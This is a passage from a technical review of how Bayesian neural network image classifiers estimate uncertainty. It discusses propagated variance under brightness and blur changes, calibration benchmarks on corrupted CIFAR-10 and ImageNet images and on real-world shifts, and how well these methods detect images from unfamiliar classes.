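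Other changes to an image lower the first-layer variance. Halving the brightness divides it by four, and a completely black image has none. Blur lowers it too. If blur turns four pixels with values 0, 1, 0 and 1 into 0.5 each, their squared length falls from 2 to 1. If the network subtracts each image's average brightness, the squared length measures contrast, which fog would reduce. Dark, blurred and foggy photographs are often harder to classify, so a warning signal should rise on them rather than fall.

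The softmax complicates this, because its slope depends on the logits. In a ReLU network without biases, halving all the pixel values halves the logits and divides their variances by four. The table shows a two-class example in which the logit gap and its variance are both 4 at full brightness.

| Brightness | Logit gap | Gap variance | Probability of the predicted class | Output variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
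| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.0012 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.0110 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.0097 |
| 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.0035 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Halving the brightness makes the output variance almost nine times as large, even though the variance of the logits falls. The increase comes entirely from the lower softmax probability, which an ordinary classifier also outputs. As the image darkens further, the output variance falls, reaching zero on the black image even though that image contains no information about the class.

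Dera and colleagues do not report how well the propagated variance detects noise compared with either of two signals that are simpler to compute, the softmax confidence of the mean network and the sum of squared pixels. Both comparisons would be needed to show that the variance adds information.

Layer normalisation removes much of the dependence on brightness. If the means entering the layer halve and the variances fall to a quarter, the divisor also halves, and the output stays the same apart from the effect of any additive constants. The vision transformers of Wieczorek and colleagues are therefore less exposed to this problem. Batch normalisation does not protect against it in this way because it divides by stored constants.

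### What a shared variance cannot represent

Weight uncertainty can in principle distinguish an unfamiliar patch from a merely bright one. With a general covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for the kernel, the first-layer variance is $x^\top \Sigma x$, which depends on the direction of $x$ as well as its length. The training data determine the weights well along directions in which the training patches vary a lot, and poorly along other directions.

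When a kernel with two weights is trained on smooth images, in which neighbouring pixels are nearly equal, the data determine the sum of the weights well but constrain their difference only weakly. The posterior variance might be, for example, 0.001 along the direction (1, 1) and 0.1 along (1, −1).

| Patch | Squared length | Variance with correlated weights | Variance with a shared $\sigma^2$ of 0.01 |
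|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), familiar | 2 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| (1, −1), unfamiliar | 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

With correlated weights, the variance is 100 times as large for the unfamiliar patch as for the familiar one, whereas with a shared variance it is the same for both. Giving each weight its own variance would not help, because $\sigma_1^2 x_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 x_2^2$ does not depend on the signs of the pixels. Dera and colleagues propose a Kronecker covariance that could represent the difference, but they train an isotropic version that cannot. Deeper layers may still separate familiar from unfamiliar images through the means of their features, though the same limit applies to the variance that each kernel itself contributes.

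### Tests on corrupted images

CIFAR-10-C is the standard test of robustness to everyday image damage. It contains CIFAR-10 test images altered with noise, blur, weather effects such as fog, and digital artefacts, each at five levels of intensity. ImageNet-C is the equivalent for ImageNet.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under such shifts. On MNIST digits that were rotated or moved sideways, variational inference with sampled weights gave the best probabilities under strong shift, although it was the least accurate method on unaltered digits. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ensembles of ten ordinary networks did best overall. The researchers conclude that the ranking of methods on MNIST does not reflect their ranking on other data. Variance curves measured on MNIST may therefore not generalise either.

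The table gives the median and the upper quartile of the ECE over all corrupted versions of each test set.

| Method | CIFAR-10 median | CIFAR-10 upper quartile | ImageNet median | ImageNet upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Variational inference | 6.4% | 18.7% | not tested | not tested |
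| Ensemble | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

The variational network for CIFAR-10 had random weights in only one layer of each residual branch, and Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to get variational inference working on ImageNet. Ordinary networks with twice as many kernels were no better calibrated, so the ensemble's advantage does not come from its size alone. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit.

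Temperature scaling loses much of its benefit on strongly corrupted images because it applies the same constant to every image. A propagated variance could adapt to each image, but the scaling factors in CVP, the method of Wieczorek and colleagues, are also constants fitted on familiar images. They may therefore be wrong for corrupted images, even if the variance itself responds to the corruption.

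Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, tested newer methods on CIFAR-10-C, all with a 20-layer ResNet. One of them, SWAG, fits a correlated Gaussian to the values the weights take late in training. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

| Method | Unaltered images | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 92.5%, 4.5% | 87.2%, 8.0% | 80.5%, 12.8% | 68.9%, 21.7% |
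| Bayes by Backprop | 89.8%, 4.6% | 83.9%, 8.3% | 73.5%, 15.4% | 58.4%, 26.8% |
| Dropout | 92.7%, 0.8% | 87.2%, 1.1% | 77.7%, 4.7% | 62.9%, 14.1% |
| SWAG | 92.1%, 4.2% | 87.6%, 4.7% | 80.6%, 3.2% | 69.6%, 1.8% |
| Deep ensemble | 94.4%, 1.0% | 90.3%, 1.4% | 83.8%, 2.7% | 73.3%, 7.5% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 90.3%, 6.9% | 83.4%, 6.6% | 72.4%, 2.0% | 59.2%, 5.5% |

Bayes by Backprop is less accurate than the ordinary network at every level of corruption. Its calibration is no better on unaltered images and worse on the most corrupted ones. The deep ensemble has the highest accuracy throughout.

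Seligmann and colleagues also report a signed calibration error, which equals accuracy minus average confidence. Subtracting it from the accuracy gives the average confidence, so one can work out how far confidence falls as the images get worse. From unaltered images to level 5, the falls in percentage points are:

| Method | Fall in accuracy | Fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 23.6 | 6.4 |
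| Bayes by Backprop | 31.4 | 9.2 |
| Dropout | 29.8 | 15.0 |
| SWAG | 22.5 | 17.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 21.1 | 13.3 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 31.1 | 18.9 |

For every ten points of accuracy lost, confidence falls by about 2.9 points with Bayes by Backprop and 2.7 with the ordinary network. The independent Gaussian weights in Bayes by Backprop therefore hardly make confidence more responsive to corruption. This may be partly because the researchers gave the divergence from the prior only a fifth of its usual weight in training, which tends to shrink the weight variances.

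SWAG's confidence falls the most, by 7.6 points for every ten points of accuracy lost. Its ECE at level 5 is very low also partly because it is underconfident by 4.2 points on unaltered images. When accuracy falls faster than confidence, an underconfident network becomes well calibrated before it becomes overconfident. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also goes through this change, at around level 3.

A network can also have a low ECE on corrupted images but poor accuracy. *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference* (2020) reports tests of VOGN, an earlier variational optimiser, on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. At the mildest level, VOGN had an ECE of 3%, against 12% for an ordinary network, but it misclassified 32% of the images, against 16% for the ordinary network. An ensemble had an ECE of 4% and misclassified 13%.

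None of these tests used the version of IVON that CVP relies on. Seligmann and colleagues tested an earlier implementation, but it reached only 84.2% accuracy on unaltered images, so its results are weak evidence about current IVON networks.

### Shifts that occur in practice

Artificial corruptions may not represent the changes in the images a classifier receives in use. Seligmann and colleagues therefore also used data from WILDS, a collection of tasks with real distribution shifts. In one task, a 50-layer ResNet identifies animals in photographs from automatic cameras and is tested on photographs from cameras at new locations. In the Bayes by Backprop network, only the last layer's weights were treated as random variables.

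| Method | Accuracy at new locations | ECE at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 70.8% | 14.0% |
| Bayes by Backprop, last layer | 71.8% | 9.7% |
| Deep ensemble | 75.2% | 1.9% |

Here weight uncertainty improves calibration, though much less than an ensemble does, and the results vary by task. On microscope images of cells, Bayes by Backprop was significantly less accurate than the non-variational methods. On two text tasks, it was among the most accurate methods, and ensembles brought no benefit. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the ensembles failed there because all their members started from the same pretrained weights and ended up too similar.

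On CIFAR-10, Bayes by Backprop took roughly five times as long to train as an ordinary network, about the same as a five-member ensemble.

Some of the performance loss under a shift is unrelated to uncertain weights. On another WILDS task, Seligmann and colleagues replaced the stored batch normalisation statistics with statistics from the test images, which removed the entire performance gap between familiar and shifted images. The propagation rule for batch normalisation treats the stored statistics as exact constants, so the variance does not reflect their mismatch with the shifted images. Replacing the statistics requires a batch of test images, so it does not work on a single photograph.

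### Why a more accurate posterior can do worse

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo comes closest to the true posterior, yet at level 5 it is almost ten points less accurate than the ordinary network. Izmailov and colleagues found that their Bayesian networks did worse than ordinary ones under random noise. Their Bayesian networks beat deep ensembles on unaltered images but fell behind them on several corruptions at intensity 4 of CIFAR-10-C. On MNIST, the Bayesian networks were competitive on sheared, scaled, rotated or moved digits.

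The cause is the same as for Gaussian noise. A corruption can activate weights that the training data left undetermined, which adds random terms to the network's output. Noise creates pixel combinations that almost never appear in the training images. Averaging does less harm on moved or rotated digits, perhaps because they still consist of smooth strokes.

The random terms that make the average prediction less accurate also make the sampled networks disagree, which is a useful warning. First-order propagation could in theory provide this warning without the loss of accuracy, because it predicts with the mean weights and reports the variance separately. The fitted distribution would need a large variance in the weight directions that the training data leave undetermined and a small variance elsewhere. The isotropic kernels of Dera and colleagues cannot do this because they have the same variance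 in every direction.

Another approach corrects the features instead of the weights. *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks* (2022) introduces ShiftMatch, which adjusts the features of the test images so their statistics match those of the training images. The paper applies it to the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo networks for CIFAR-10. It also works on ordinary networks, and on ImageNet it did better than recomputing batch normalisation statistics at test time.

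### Images from unfamiliar classes

A harder case is an image that belongs to none of the classes the network was trained on. Researchers usually test this by giving a CIFAR-10 classifier photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset and checking whether its uncertainty is higher than on CIFAR-10 test images. The score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a random SVHN image gets a higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 test image, so guessing would score 50%.

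*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) reports that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which approximates the posterior accurately, beat deep ensembles at detecting both SVHN and CIFAR-100 images. A network can therefore be better at detecting images from other datasets even when it is worse at classifying corrupted ones. Variational methods, which need less computation, can also work. *Training Bayesian Neural Networks with Sparse Subspace Variational Inference* (2024) reports an AUROC of 93% for SVHN and 86% for CIFAR-100, whose images look more like those in CIFAR-10, but the comparison doesn't include a deep ensemble.

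*Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner, 2026) includes one. The paper's own method switches randomly between two activation functions and measures the variance over five passes. The second column of results is for a tissue image classifier that has to recognise blood cell images as unfamiliar.

| Method | AUROC, CIFAR-10 against SVHN | AUROC, tissue against blood cells |
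|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 84.2% | 89.4% |
| Laplace approximation | 92.6% | 44.7% |
| Deep ensemble | 91.9% | 86.0% |
| Random activation functions | 95.1% | 94.9% |

A single network can therefore outperform an ensemble at this task. The Laplace approximation does slightly better than the ensemble on the first pair but worse than guessing on the second, so a method that works on SVHN may not give useful warnings on other datasets.

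There is little evidence of how moment propagation performs on images that differ from the training data. Sarhangzadeh and colleagues cite Gast and Roth's method but do not test it. Wieczorek and colleagues leave detecting unfamiliar images to future work, and their main experiments include no corrupted images. Dera and colleagues motivate their networks with the example of a tumour whose shape is absent from the training data, but their tests on brain scans add only noise and adversarial changes. If an unfamiliar image had lower contrast than the training images, their networks would compute a lower first-layer variance for it.
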